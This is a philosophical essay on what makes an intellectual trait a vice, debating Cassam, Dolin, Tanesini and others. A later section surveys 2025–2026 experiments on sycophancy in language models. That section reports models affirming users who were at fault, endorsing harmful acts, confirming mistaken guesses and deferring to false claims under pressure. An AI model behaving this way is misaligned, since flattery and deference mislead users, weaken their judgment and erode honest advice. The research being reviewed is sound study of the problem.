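An insatiable appetite for celebrity gossip or sports trivia is an example of what Battaly calls epistemic self-indulgence. Crerar used it against Driver in a 2018 dissertation. Trivial truths are easy to find, so a person devoted to them may end up with more true beliefs than most people. Dolin uses the example against Cassam, who usually replies that when a vice produces true beliefs, they are unjustified, as a dogmatist's are. But a woman obsessed with football results may read reliable newspapers, draw sensible conclusions and correct her mistakes. She gains plenty of knowledge, and people may still fairly criticise her if she neglects her health or her marriage.

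Dolin suggests that Cassam could say vices systematically obstruct *valuable* knowledge. This fits the complaint people would make about the woman obsessed with scores, since they would mind what she hasn't found out because of the scores, not that she knows them. Cassam would then need an account of which knowledge is valuable, and Dolin isn't sure how he would provide one. But Cassam has good reason to want one anyway. Suppose the woman learns 500 scores in a week when she would otherwise have learnt that the pain in her chest needs treatment. If Cassam only counts pieces of knowledge, she has gained by her obsession, which is absurd. A theory that judges traits by their effects on knowledge therefore has to consider how much the knowledge matters. With that change, the trivia case is no longer a counterexample.

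Dolin's other objection concerns people who can't learn anything for the moment, whatever they do. Writers on moral virtue such as Robert Adams have pointed out that helpless people can still be virtuous. Someone too ill to do anything for others can be grateful to the people who look after her. Dolin thinks the same is true of intellectual virtue. A patient who can't hurry her test results shows intellectual patience if she waits calmly and impatience if she fumes, though she knows equally little either way. A man whose family history was lost when his grandparents died may go on wondering about it, or he may decide that whatever he can't know isn't worth caring about. Dolin finds the second response at least disappointing.

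The revision that let Cassam's account handle the trivia case doesn't help here. Impatience seems worse when the missing information is trivial, such as what someone is having for lunch, while a lack of wonder seems worse when the subject is important.

Cassam has a better reply. His definition is about traits, and a trait can be a vice without obstructing knowledge on every occasion, including those in these examples. Dolin accepts that impatience can obstruct knowledge. The woman who fumes in the waiting room will probably also skim the report and interrupt the doctor's explanation of it. To refute Cassam, Dolin needs a vice that shows itself only when knowledge is out of reach. Indifference to the unknowable might be such a trait, but it is far from clear that a man has a vice if he is curious about everything he could find out and indifferent only to the rest.

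This reply does not fully answer the objection. The woman's anger in the waiting room seems open to criticism in itself, but Cassam can explain the criticism only by pointing to the effects of impatience at other times. Driver had the same difficulty with the paralysed patient's secret schadenfreude.

### Well-meaning thinkers who know too little

Dolin also describes people he calls prematurely humble. A woman who grew up among domineering know-it-alls, for example, might be determined not to become one. Any feeling of confidence reminds her of them, so she suppresses it. She is slow to form new beliefs and abandons old ones too easily, much as a sycophantic model may drop a correct answer when a user questions it. By Cassam's standard, this lack of confidence regularly deprives her of knowledge. Other people are prematurely autonomous. Their families or churches taught them to believe obediently,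 and after breaking away they think for themselves, but badly, because they haven't learnt how to gather or weigh evidence. Most of the beliefs they form this way are unjustified.

Dolin thinks that neither kind of person deserves blame or even criticism. They acquired their traits partly through their own choices, but they made those choices to escape bad intellectual habits. They need gentle guidance, and would be to blame only if they kept resisting it. Dolin can see why Cassam thinks the young Taliban recruit's dogmatism reflects badly on him, but doesn't think these people's traits reflect badly on them.

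Good intentions are not always an excuse. A surgeon who keeps botching operations can't defend himself by saying that he is trying his best. Dolin replies that it is much easier to see that an operation has gone wrong than to see that one has too few beliefs, and that surgeons are supposed to be experts. These differences are real, but they weaken Dolin's case for a theory based on motives. The surgeon may mean just as well as the humble woman does, so if he deserves criticism and she doesn't, the reason must be what each of them could be expected to notice or know.

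The name may also partly explain the verdict. "Premature humility" sounds like an undeveloped virtue, but Cassam calls a very similar trait underconfidence and counts it as a vice. According to Dolin, Plakias (2020) also regards underconfidence as a vice open to criticism but directs the criticism at the thinker's environment. In the humble woman's case, that would mean criticising the know-it-alls who raised her. We could then admit that something is wrong with how she thinks without holding it against her. Cassam would have to change his definition to accept this, because for him a vice has to reflect badly on the person who has it. If it were enough to criticise the person's surroundings, the damage that lead pipes do to a child's intellect might count as a vice too.

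An older example by Montmarquet raises the same question about dogmatism, a more familiar vice. A woman who fears that she is gullible stops listening to opposing views and ends up dogmatic. Tanesini (2018), in *Epistemic Vice and Motivation*, names her Gail and offers two interpretations. Gail may have misjudged how open-minded she ought to be, in which case she behaves like a dogmatist without being one. Or she may have started ignoring objections as a precaution until avoiding them became an end in itself, in which case she is dogmatic but also has a bad motive. Dolin's humble woman could change in the same way if her distaste for confidence outlasted any wish to think well, so whether she has a vice may depend on how far that change has gone.

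Madison's *Is Open-Mindedness Truth-Conducive?* raises a more general doubt about judging thinkers by their results. Madison imagines Alys, an open-minded and careful thinker who is learning Welsh. Her mischievous teacher tells her that Welsh is spoken natively only in Wales and perhaps near the English border. She believes him, as anyone would, but there is a Welsh-speaking colony in Patagonia. Madison then supposes that all her other beliefs are like this one, because everything around her is misleading and nobody corrects her. Her open-mindedness gives her reasonable beliefs that are mostly false. Montmarquet's story of the demon who deceives Galileo raises the same difficulty, and it seems just as wrong to say that Alys has a vice.

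Linda Zagzebski had replied to Montmarquet that people would stop considering open-mindedness a virtue if they found out it didn't lead to truth. Madison imagines a woman who has been open-minded, insightful and intellectually courageous all her life. As she is dying, evidence emerges that these traits have led her to many false beliefs. People might no longer recommend the traits, but they wouldn't conclude that she had led a life of intellectual vice. The evidence might also be misleading, so people's reaction to it can't settle whether the traits are virtues.

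Madison argues against virtue reliabilism, the view that intellectual virtues are traits that reliably lead to true beliefs. The argument applies directly to Driver, who would have to call open-mindedness an intellectual vice in a world where it misled most people. Cassam can avoid that conclusion with the reply he gave about Galileo's lazy brother. Alys would know no more if she were closed-minded, so her open-mindedness does not deprive her of knowledge.

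The case is harder for Cassam if Alys already knew about Patagonia from her grandmother and gave up this knowledge after listening fairly to her teacher. It is harder still if the world is full of liars who seek out good listeners, while people too incurious to talk to strangers never hear the lies and keep what they know. Open-mindedness would then systematically destroy knowledge. Cassam could still deny that it is a vice, since nobody could reasonably criticise Alys for listening. That seems right, but the answer now depends entirely on the condition about criticism and no longer on the effects of her trait.

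### What the condition about criticism adds

Dolin argues that vices deserve criticism because they are bad, so a theory of what makes them bad shouldn't include the condition that they deserve criticism. Dolin allows that responsibility can help determine what the theory covers, such as dogmatism but not Alzheimer's disease, but thinks it has no place in explaining what makes vices bad.

Cassam could accept most of this and say that the condition only separates vices from other obstacles to knowledge. But he would still have to explain what people with vices are being criticized for. It can't be only for obstructing knowledge, since Alzheimer's disease does that too. This problem damages his theory more than any of the counterexamples, because he needs something besides effects to explain why anyone deserves criticism.

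Cassam answers that dogmatism, unlike the disease, is part of who a person is. Tanesini finds it surprising that he doesn't say more about this distinction, given how much depends on it, and fills the gap with an account by the philosopher David Shoemaker. On this account, a trait belongs to a person's "deep self" if it helps cause the values she endorses and the concerns she identifies with, and also fits their content. Arrogance, for example, shapes a man's opinion of his colleagues and what he thinks they owe him, whereas short-sightedness has no such influence on anyone's values. A learning disability may limit what a person is able to care about, but the things she does care about often don't express it.

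The obsequious man's trait probably passes this test, since it goes with his sincere conviction that kind people never criticise. But the trait of Dolin's humble woman seems to pass it too, because she identifies with humility and it governs what she is willing to believe. The test can show that a trait is truly hers without showing whether it reflects well or badly on her. If its bad effects decide that, she deserves criticism, and Cassam has to reject Dolin's verdict. If her good motives decide it, Cassam needs motives in his theory.

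Battaly raised a different problem in 2019, which Tanesini sets out as a dilemma. Cassam counts implicit biases as epistemic vices. A woman might sincerely believe in racial equality but automatically associate some racial groups with violence. If this bias doesn't reflect badly on her, Cassam can't blame her for it, because he holds that people are to blame only for what reflects badly on them, and so the bias would not be a vice. If it does reflect badly on her, it must be part of who she is, even though she would reject it. But if something she rejects can be part of who she is, it is hard to see why her short-sightedness can't be part of her too.

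Tanesini reports that Cassam would say the woman's bias reflects badly on her but short-sightedness does not. Tanesini recommends that he give up the claim that people are to blame only for what reflects badly on them. The bias conflicts with the woman's values, so it isn't part of her deep self, but she can reduce it by working on her habits and may be to blame if she doesn't. Similarly, a man can be to blame for an occasional bout of wishful thinking that is out of character.

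On this revised view, a vice is a psychological feature that does epistemic harm and for which the person is either to blame or open to criticism as a thinker. That looks like two definitions joined together. Tanesini tries to connect them by considering why people accuse one another of vices. Sometimes they want to hold someone up as an example to avoid, as Aesop does with the rooster that crows over a beaten rival until an eagle carries it off. This works whether or not the person can change. At other times they want a response, such as an apology or better behaviour. Only the demand for better behaviour clearly requires that the person be able to change.

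The usefulness of warning other people explains why they go on criticising a trait that its bearer can't get rid of, but not why the criticism is fair to him. A warning about the young man in the Swat Valley may be useful to others even if he deserves only pity. Tanesini thinks holding someone up as a bad example expresses disdain for his character, and the usefulness of the example can't show that he has earned it.

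### Whether bad motives do better

Dolin's remedy is to bring in motives. The trivia lover wants trivial knowledge too much, the impatient patient wants her results immediately, and the man without wonder doesn't care about what he can't know. All three have vices because their motives are faulty. The humble woman has no vice because she wants to think well. A motive-based theory therefore gives all the verdicts Dolin wants, although Dolin doesn't claim that this is enough reason to accept it.

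It has more trouble with Crerar's examples of people who want the truth and still have vices. One is Galileo. According to Robert Roberts and Jay Wood, his arrogance led him to ignore other scientists' work that could have improved his own and to overrate his arguments that the earth goes round the sun. Crerar also invents a politician called Dave, who comes from a rich family and went to the best schools. Dave thinks that only highly educated people who argue dispassionately are worth listening to. When he considers a policy that would hurt a marginalised group, he truly wants to know what it will do, but he discounts the group's warnings and trusts advisers who play down the damage because he thinks they are more reliable. Crerar thinks that Dave and Galileo both have vices, because they should have known better and their faults reveal what kind of people they are.

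A defender of motive-based theories could point to Galileo's and Dave's immediate aims, such as Galileo's aim of dismissing his critics. Crerar answers that such aims aren't bad in themselves, since a good inquirer also sometimes prefers one person's word to another's or ends an inquiry. On a motive-based theory, these aims are bad only when they come from an underlying dislike of knowledge or indifference to it, and Galileo and Dave have neither.

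Crerar and Madison both argue that vice needs no bad motive, but their arguments do not amount to a defence of obstructivism. Crerar doubts that Cassam's conspiracy theorist Oliver has a vice at all, because Oliver may simply lack the ability to recognise reliable sources. Crerar also explains why vice needs no bad motive by appealing to blame instead of effects. People earn praise for giving to charity only if they do it for the right reasons, but a man who carelessly walks off with a charity's collection box, without noticing what it is, can be to blame without any bad motive. Madison argues that a person can be virtuously open-minded without being motivated by truth, and that vice presumably needs no special motive either. This argument is weaker, because Crerar has shown that such inferences from virtue to vice are unsafe.

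Tanesini replies that Galileo must have a bad motive that he doesn't recognise. An imaginary Copernicus who overrated himself and dismissed his critics through an honest mistake would be misguided but not arrogant. Galileo differs because he resents other people's achievements and would be bitterly disappointed if someone else made his discovery. He may sincerely think he is acting out of love of truth, just as Othello thinks he is killing Desdemona because she has been unfaithful, when jealousy made him believe it. Tanesini argues that even Oblomov, who seemed to have no motive, has an aversion to intellectual effort, which explains why he takes no interest in the truth.

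This is convincing about Galileo, because arrogance usually involves a wish to be superior, but less convincing about Dave, whom Tanesini leaves aside as a similar case. Dave might be delighted if an adviser found the right answer before he did. If the imaginary Copernicus has only made an honest mistake, it is hard to see why Dave hasn't. Tanesini could insist that Dave must have a hidden motive, but if every apparent exception has one, no example could count against the theory. Cassam's way of distinguishing dogmatism from firmness had a similar weakness.

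Tanesini admits that exchanging examples like these leads to a stalemate, and offers a further argument. When people explain a belief by a vice, they criticise the believer as well as the belief, and this is legitimate only if the belief comes from a bad state of mind. That may be true, but the bad state of mind needn't be a motive. It can be another belief, such as Dave's conviction that uneducated people aren't worth listening to.

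Battaly's pluralism can accommodate most of these cases. Dolin describes it as the view that bad effects, bad motives and bad judgment can each make a trait a vice, but none of them is necessary. Dave's fault could then lie in his judgment. A demagogue who values manipulation above truth could have a vice even if his audience happened to become better informed. Cassam has given no argument against this last claim. Dolin points out that Cassam's case against motives shows at most that a vice does not require a bad motive, which leaves open whether a bad motive is enough to make a trait a vice.

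Dolin ends by suggesting that intellectual vices may be bad because of either their effects or their motives. This is hard to reconcile with what Dolin says about the humble woman. If bad effects are enough, she has a vice, and so does anyone with a poor memory. A pluralist can avoid this by saying that bad effects are enough only in traits of a certain kind, but then faces Cassam's problem of saying which kind. Pluralism is still an improvement on a theory based on effects alone, because it can explain what is wrong with the demagogue.

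Cassam himself has become more cautious about accusing people of vices. Dolin discusses two of his papers, from 2023 and 2024, in which he warns philosophers not to be too quick to call vaccine-hesitant parents gullible. Cassam says critics should first try to understand these parents from their own point of view, including their motives and purposes. Both papers begin with his usual definition of vice, so Dolin concludes that he hasn't changed his theory, on which good motives don't keep a trait from being a vice. Dolin thinks Cassam must either restate his warning in terms of effects or, preferably, add bad motives to the theory.

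Cassam could also reply that a person's motives can be evidence of which traits she has. Suppose a mother refuses a vaccine after reading an alarming website, and her doctor takes her for gullible. When he asks why she refused, he learns that his clinic ignored her last three complaints and that one of them turned out to be serious. She distrusts the clinic because of this, and she may be wrong about the vaccine without being gullible. The doctor had to ask about her reasons to find this out, but it doesn't follow that gullibility is bad because of its motives. Cassam's wording allows for this, since he writes of revealing people's "underlying motives and thinking". If the mother does believe every website she reads, wanting the best for her child doesn't make her less gullible, although it may be a reason to criticise her more gently.

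## What experiments of 2025 and 2026 show about the effects of sycophancy

Driver, Hartman and Cassam disagree about which bad effects make a trait a vice, but all of them need evidence that the trait has those effects systematically. It would be hard to measure how an obsequious man affects his friends over the years. Sycophancy in language models is easier to study, because researchers can have a model agree with one group of users, treat a second group differently, and compare the two. The conclusions they can draw depend on whether the second group gets criticism, impartial advice or no conversation at all.

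### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers affirmed something the user had done or was thinking of doing. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the models affirmed the user far more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had voted to blame the poster, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Given 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

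The study's best-known figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, which is a difference in percentage points. On everyday advice, people affirmed the user in 39% of cases and the models averaged 48 points higher, or about 87%. A relative increase of 49% would have brought the rate to only about 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the least sycophantic model was 38 points above the human rate and the most sycophantic was 55 points above.

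Some of this gap may reflect which humans the researchers chose. In July 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, printed *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that popular online comments and expert answers may not resemble real social life, where people are often sycophantic too. In their response, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is perfect. They chose people with no stake in the quarrel because users often regard a chatbot as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results with paid online workers. They leave open whether friends' responses would have been closer to the models' or further from them.

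Meng's objection matters for Bradley's view that a trait is a vice only by comparison with some alternative. A model may be much more sycophantic than a stranger but no worse than an affectionate friend. The objection doesn't affect the experiments in the rest of the study, which compare one AI response with another.

### Talking over a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum, as the person the forum had blamed. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

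People who received the affirming response thought they were more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined quarrels and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. In letters to the other person, half of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received criticism. People still trusted the affirming model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

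These effects remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, personality and familiarity with AI. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its influence on their judgment. A warm tone did not change that influence either. The effects were stronger in people who thought their adviser was objective. According to Stanford (2026), participants considered the affirming and the critical AI equally objective, perhaps because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. For example, one user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and the model replied, in the tone of a counsellor, that this seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

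People in the comparison group had been told they were in the wrong, so part of the difference may come from criticism making them humbler. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, using a second model call to remove any validating language from the neutral AI's responses. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The two results are compatible, since people can feel more justified without blaming the other person more. But the evidence that affirmation is worse than criticism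 is much stronger than the evidence that it is worse than neutrality.

It is also unclear how often the affirmation was mistaken. In the imagined quarrels, the forum's verdict is some reason to think it was. In the real quarrels, nobody had established who was to blame, and some participants may have been right to become surer of themselves. It is therefore hardest to say that participants' judgment got worse in the experiment with the most realistic conversations.

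### Five confirming replies

It is easier to tell when agreement has misled someone if the question is one of fact. Suppose a user thinks her idea has an even chance of being right and asks a chatbot about it. She gets five replies that support the idea and treats each one as doubling the odds that it is right. The odds rise from even to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

If the source is honest, she might be right to double her odds after each supporting reply. Suppose the source supports true ideas 80% of the time and false ones 40% of the time, with each reply independent of the others. A supporting reply is then twice as likely if the idea is true, so doubling the odds is correct. If 1,000 users bring in ideas, half of them true, about 164 of the true ideas and 5 of the false ones will get five supporting replies in a row. These users will reach 97% confidence and be right about 97%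 of the time. If the source is completely sycophantic, it supports every idea, so all 1,000 users reach 97% confidence even though 500 of them are wrong.

These users, who are neither vain nor careless, reason correctly from a false assumption about where the replies come from. If they knew that the chatbot supported everything, they would give its replies no weight and stay at even odds, like the people in the town where everybody discounts praise.

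Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a more general result. A user with initial data d₀ gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h\*, with probability p(h\* | d₀) and tells the chatbot what it is. An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and gives her data from the process she is trying to understand. As the data accumulate, she comes to favour the hypothesis that predicts them best, which will be the true one if she has considered it.

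A sycophantic chatbot instead gives her the kind of data she would expect if h\* were true. She updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the new data. Batista and Griffiths average the result over all the hypotheses she might have picked and all the data she might then have received, and get p(h | d₀), the probability she started with. A large group of such users therefore gets no closer to the truth. But each user who keeps asking about the same hypothesis becomes more and more confident in it.

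They tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was simply that all three numbers are even, but it is natural to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Four of the groups differed as follows:

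| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Every sequence chosen to fit a guess also satisfied the true rule, so a chatbot can mislead people this way without telling them anything false. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but no instructions about which numbers to choose, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The praise itself therefore does not seem to have hindered people.

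The evidence about confidence is stronger than the evidence about discovery. People who saw fitting sequences became more confident and people who saw contradicting ones became less so, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But 8.4% of the first group found the rule, compared with 14.1% of the second, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The large gap in discovery is between the ordinary chatbot and random numbers, but about 16% of the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw fitting sequences. The puzzle also took about five minutes and had no consequences for the participants, whereas someone deciding whether to invest her savings might ask another source.

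### Three weeks of advice

Because people return to chatbots, the small effects of one conversation might grow over time, or friends might correct them. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group had no conversations with an AI. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical approval is most likely to do harm in such cases.

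People who used the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and seemed to arise because the AI made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. They also came to see turning to the AI with a personal problem as nearly as good as turning to friends and family. They spent no less time with others, and the researchers found no difference in intellectual humility, in how well participants felt other people understood them, or in emotional well-being. The effects were no greater among people with weak social ties, although news reports about sycophantic chatbots have concentrated on vulnerable users who became deluded or harmed themselves.

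The same experiments provide the best evidence that affirmation does people some good. Users of the sycophantic AI felt better after each conversation and more understood than users of the other two versions. When 500 other people tried all three, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Hume would call this quality immediately agreeable. Driver would presumably have to count the pleasure as a good too, but the researchers found no sign that it led to the lasting benefits that usually come from feeling understood by another person.

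Some users report more lasting benefits. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions about ChatGPT. About 10% of them were positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, including one about a woman whose mental health had improved, and about 9% expressed serious concern. People who discuss sycophancy online are not typical users, and their stories can't show how they would have fared with a kind but candid adviser. In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne describes an MIT experiment that may help to settle this by varying flattery separately from the accuracy of the advice. The researchers suspect that someone with little confidence or expertise might make better use of sound advice if it came with some flattery.

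Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found less harm than the earlier studies might suggest. They compared the default version of GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or extremely sycophantic. Two hundred people discussed questions such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in how good the final emails were. People lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default version. Participants also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying.

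It was hard to go wrong in either task, since the question of the four-day week has no agreed answer and the emails were easy. Naveed and Fain could also have missed a small effect, because they had only about 50 people for each version. In a separate test, they had a simulated user keep pressing the models to accept false answers to factual questions. At the end, the objective version was still right on 81.9% of the questions, the ordinary one on 59.6% and the extremely sycophantic one on 8.7%. A user who relied on the extremely sycophantic version for medical facts would be much worse off than one who wanted help with a letter to a landlord. The harm therefore depends on what people use the model for, so it is difficult to say how much harm sycophancy does in general.

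### Warmth, deference and stubbornness

These experiments show how talking to a sycophantic model affects people. How much harm actual models do also depends on how sycophantic they are, which developers can change without meaning to. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style without changing their factual content, and trained five models on them. The warm models then answered questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user mentioned a false belief, such as thinking that London is the capital of France. It was about 12 points when the user said they were sad, even without mentioning a false belief.

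Retraining alone does not explain this, because three of the models did about as well as their original versions, or better, after the same training with cold, concise responses. The researchers tested the models' answers but did not observe any users. Cheng and colleagues had found that a warm tone did not change a reply's influence on people when its content stayed the same. But developers may be unable to train a model to sound warmer without also changing the content of its replies. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o's personality in April 2025 because it was too flattering.

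Newer models differ greatly in how sycophantic they are. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tested 18 of them on 349 factual claims. For each claim, they generated 32 prompts from users who seemed to believe it, doubt it or have no view, and discarded any that contained new evidence. Other models then estimated how probable each prompt and each response made the claim sound. The Pander Score measures how far the model's expressed belief moves with the user's, on a log-odds scale, where each doubling of the odds counts as an equal step. A score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves a fifth as far as the user's.

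In August 2026, the leading models' scores in conversation ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If a model would give even odds to someone with no opinion, a score of 28 means that it would give odds of about 2.6 to 1, or 73%, to the user whose confidence has risen to 32 to 1. With a score of zero, it would still give her even odds.

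All 18 models scored higher when the user gave an instruction instead of asking a question. Botas and colleagues give the example of a doctor who says a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge. A model might challenge the claim if the doctor asked about it, but write the report without comment. On instructions where accuracy mattered, Claude Fable 5 scored 19 and GLM-5.2 scored 70. At 70, the model in the earlier example would give a probability of about 92%. A model that shows no sycophancy in conversation may therefore still show some when carrying out a task.

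A model might score low on sycophancy only because it never changes its answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked whether deferring to users is part of a more general readiness to revise answers. They gave models factual questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer, and attributed the claim either to the user or to a reliable source such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a reliable source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Half of the claims were correct, so Opus 5 often rejected corrections it should have accepted. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less likely to revise their answers in response to reliable sources.

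In two smaller models, the researchers found 1,000 internal weights that supported deference to users and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Most of their other abilities stayed intact. This complicates the choice of baseline, because sycophancy may not look so bad if the only available alternative is a stubborn model. A model that weighed each claim by the evidence for it would be better than either, but Shapira and colleagues think developers will need new training methods to produce one.

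The researchers also varied who would see the answer. Models deferred to a user's false claim about as often when told that only an independent grader would read the response. This is hard to explain if models agree with false claims only to please the user, and suggests that they give a bare assertion too much weight as evidence. That would make them more like a gullible person than Aristotle's obsequious one, at least on questions of fact. They found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise for users' work or excessive approval of their behaviour.

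### One name for several behaviours

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use "sycophancy" for different things. In some papers it means agreeing with a user's claims or opinions, and in others it means flattering the user or validating the user's feelings. A model can do any of these openly, or more subtly by leaving things out. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether a model changes its answers when users challenge them, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests whether a model validates users, avoids being direct with them and accepts their framing of a problem.

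Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed considerably about which of 24 behaviours were sycophantic. Most counted unwarranted praise, for instance, while a deferential tone got a nearly neutral rating.

Different sycophantic behaviours also have different effects. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Steve Rathje and others in which validating language mainly made conversations more enjoyable, while one-sided facts mainly made people's attitudes more extreme. This fits the rule-discovery puzzle, in which the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. Nearly all of these experiments were done with American adults, who regularly felt more justified in a quarrel when a model took their side than when it criticised them, and more confident when it gave them only confirming examples than when it gave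 contrary ones. There is much less evidence that praise alone does harm. A theorist who treats sycophancy as a single trait has to add up these effects, and the total will depend on how often models do each thing. Hartman and Bronson raised a similar difficulty about how finely to divide human traits.

Some American legislators have tried to define sycophancy by its effects. According to Ye and colleagues, California's SB 1119 counts behaviour as excessively sycophantic if it is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Other bills in California and New York use similar language. This approach resembles a consequence-based account of vice, but it makes excessive sycophancy harmful by definition. If an experiment found that some kind of flattery did not impair people's decisions, that flattery would not count as excessively sycophantic. To find out whether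 sycophancy does harm, researchers have to first describe the behaviour, for example as siding with users or choosing examples that fit their guesses, and then measure its effects on them.

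## Whether an AI system is the kind of thing that can have a vice

A blunt knife regularly cuts cooks and a badly calibrated thermometer regularly misleads people, but neither has a vice. A sycophantic model therefore has a vice only if it is the kind of thing that can have one, however much harm its sycophancy does.

### What a bearer needs

Philosophers who drop the requirement of a bad motive still limit what can have a vice. Hume thought that only thinking beings can earn moral approval, and Bentham described a disposition as the sum of a man's intentions. Driver requires a psychological trait in a being that can form intentions, whether or not those intentions are bad. For Cassam, vices are traits, attitudes or ways of thinking, all of which belong to thinkers. Moore is the most permissive, because he defines virtue as a habitual disposition to perform certain actions. A language model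 that books flights might perform actions in this sense, though a thermometer does not.

It is consistent to hold that motives have nothing to do with what makes a trait bad and that only a creature with a mind can have the trait. Speeding, for example, is an offence whatever the driver's motive, but only a driver can commit it. An empty car that rolls down a hill does not commit an offence, even if it does more damage than a speeding driver would.

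It is harder to explain why minds should matter at all in a theory based on effects. Critics have accused Driver of merely stipulating that they do. Her own view of moral evaluation adds to the difficulty, because she thinks its purpose is to identify who can be relied on to do good, and someone who wants advice on a business plan has the same reason to ask this about a chatbot as about a friend. Driver could reply that people also want reliable thermometers, but words like "accurate" and "faulty" are enough to describe them. The word "vice" would be worth using only if the chatbot's trait worked enough like a human one for people to learn more from the word than from "faulty", for example about how the chatbot will behave in situations nobody has tested.

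### Virtues of a knife

Some philosophers set a lower standard. In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst defines virtues broadly as excellent dispositions and classifies them by domain, norm and mode. The domain may be moral, epistemic, aesthetic or practical. The norm is what makes the disposition excellent, such as resemblance to an admirable person, the good working of the agent's own capacities, or the production of some external good. The mode is either "reliabilist" or "responsibilist". A reliabilist virtue only has to deliver good results, while good motivation has to govern a responsibilist one. Ohlhorst counts Driver's virtues as reliabilist because her theory looks only at outcomes.

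In this scheme, a knife's sharpness is a practical virtue. Ohlhorst thinks that language models have virtues of much the same kind, because they reliably produce plausible text, and contrasts these with the virtues of a knight. A plugin that makes ChatGPT check its answer against Wikipedia counts as an auxiliary virtue, a habit-like addition that makes the system more reliable. By the same reasoning, a tendency to skip the check whenever the user sounds confident would be an auxiliary vice, and a knife's bluntness would be a vice too. Driver would deny that a blunt knife has a vice, so her theory is reliabilist in how it treats outcomes but excludes some things that the scheme counts as virtues or vices.

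Ohlhorst sees two ways forward. The conservative one is to accept that AI systems aren't agents and credit them only with virtues that don't require agency. The liberal one is to treat agency as a matter of degree and look for systems that weigh reasons before they decide. Ohlhorst doubted that many existing systems could do this, and wrote that machine learning models cannot plan or really solve problems. Current models do plan and carry out long tasks, so that judgment is out of date and the case for the liberal approach is now stronger.

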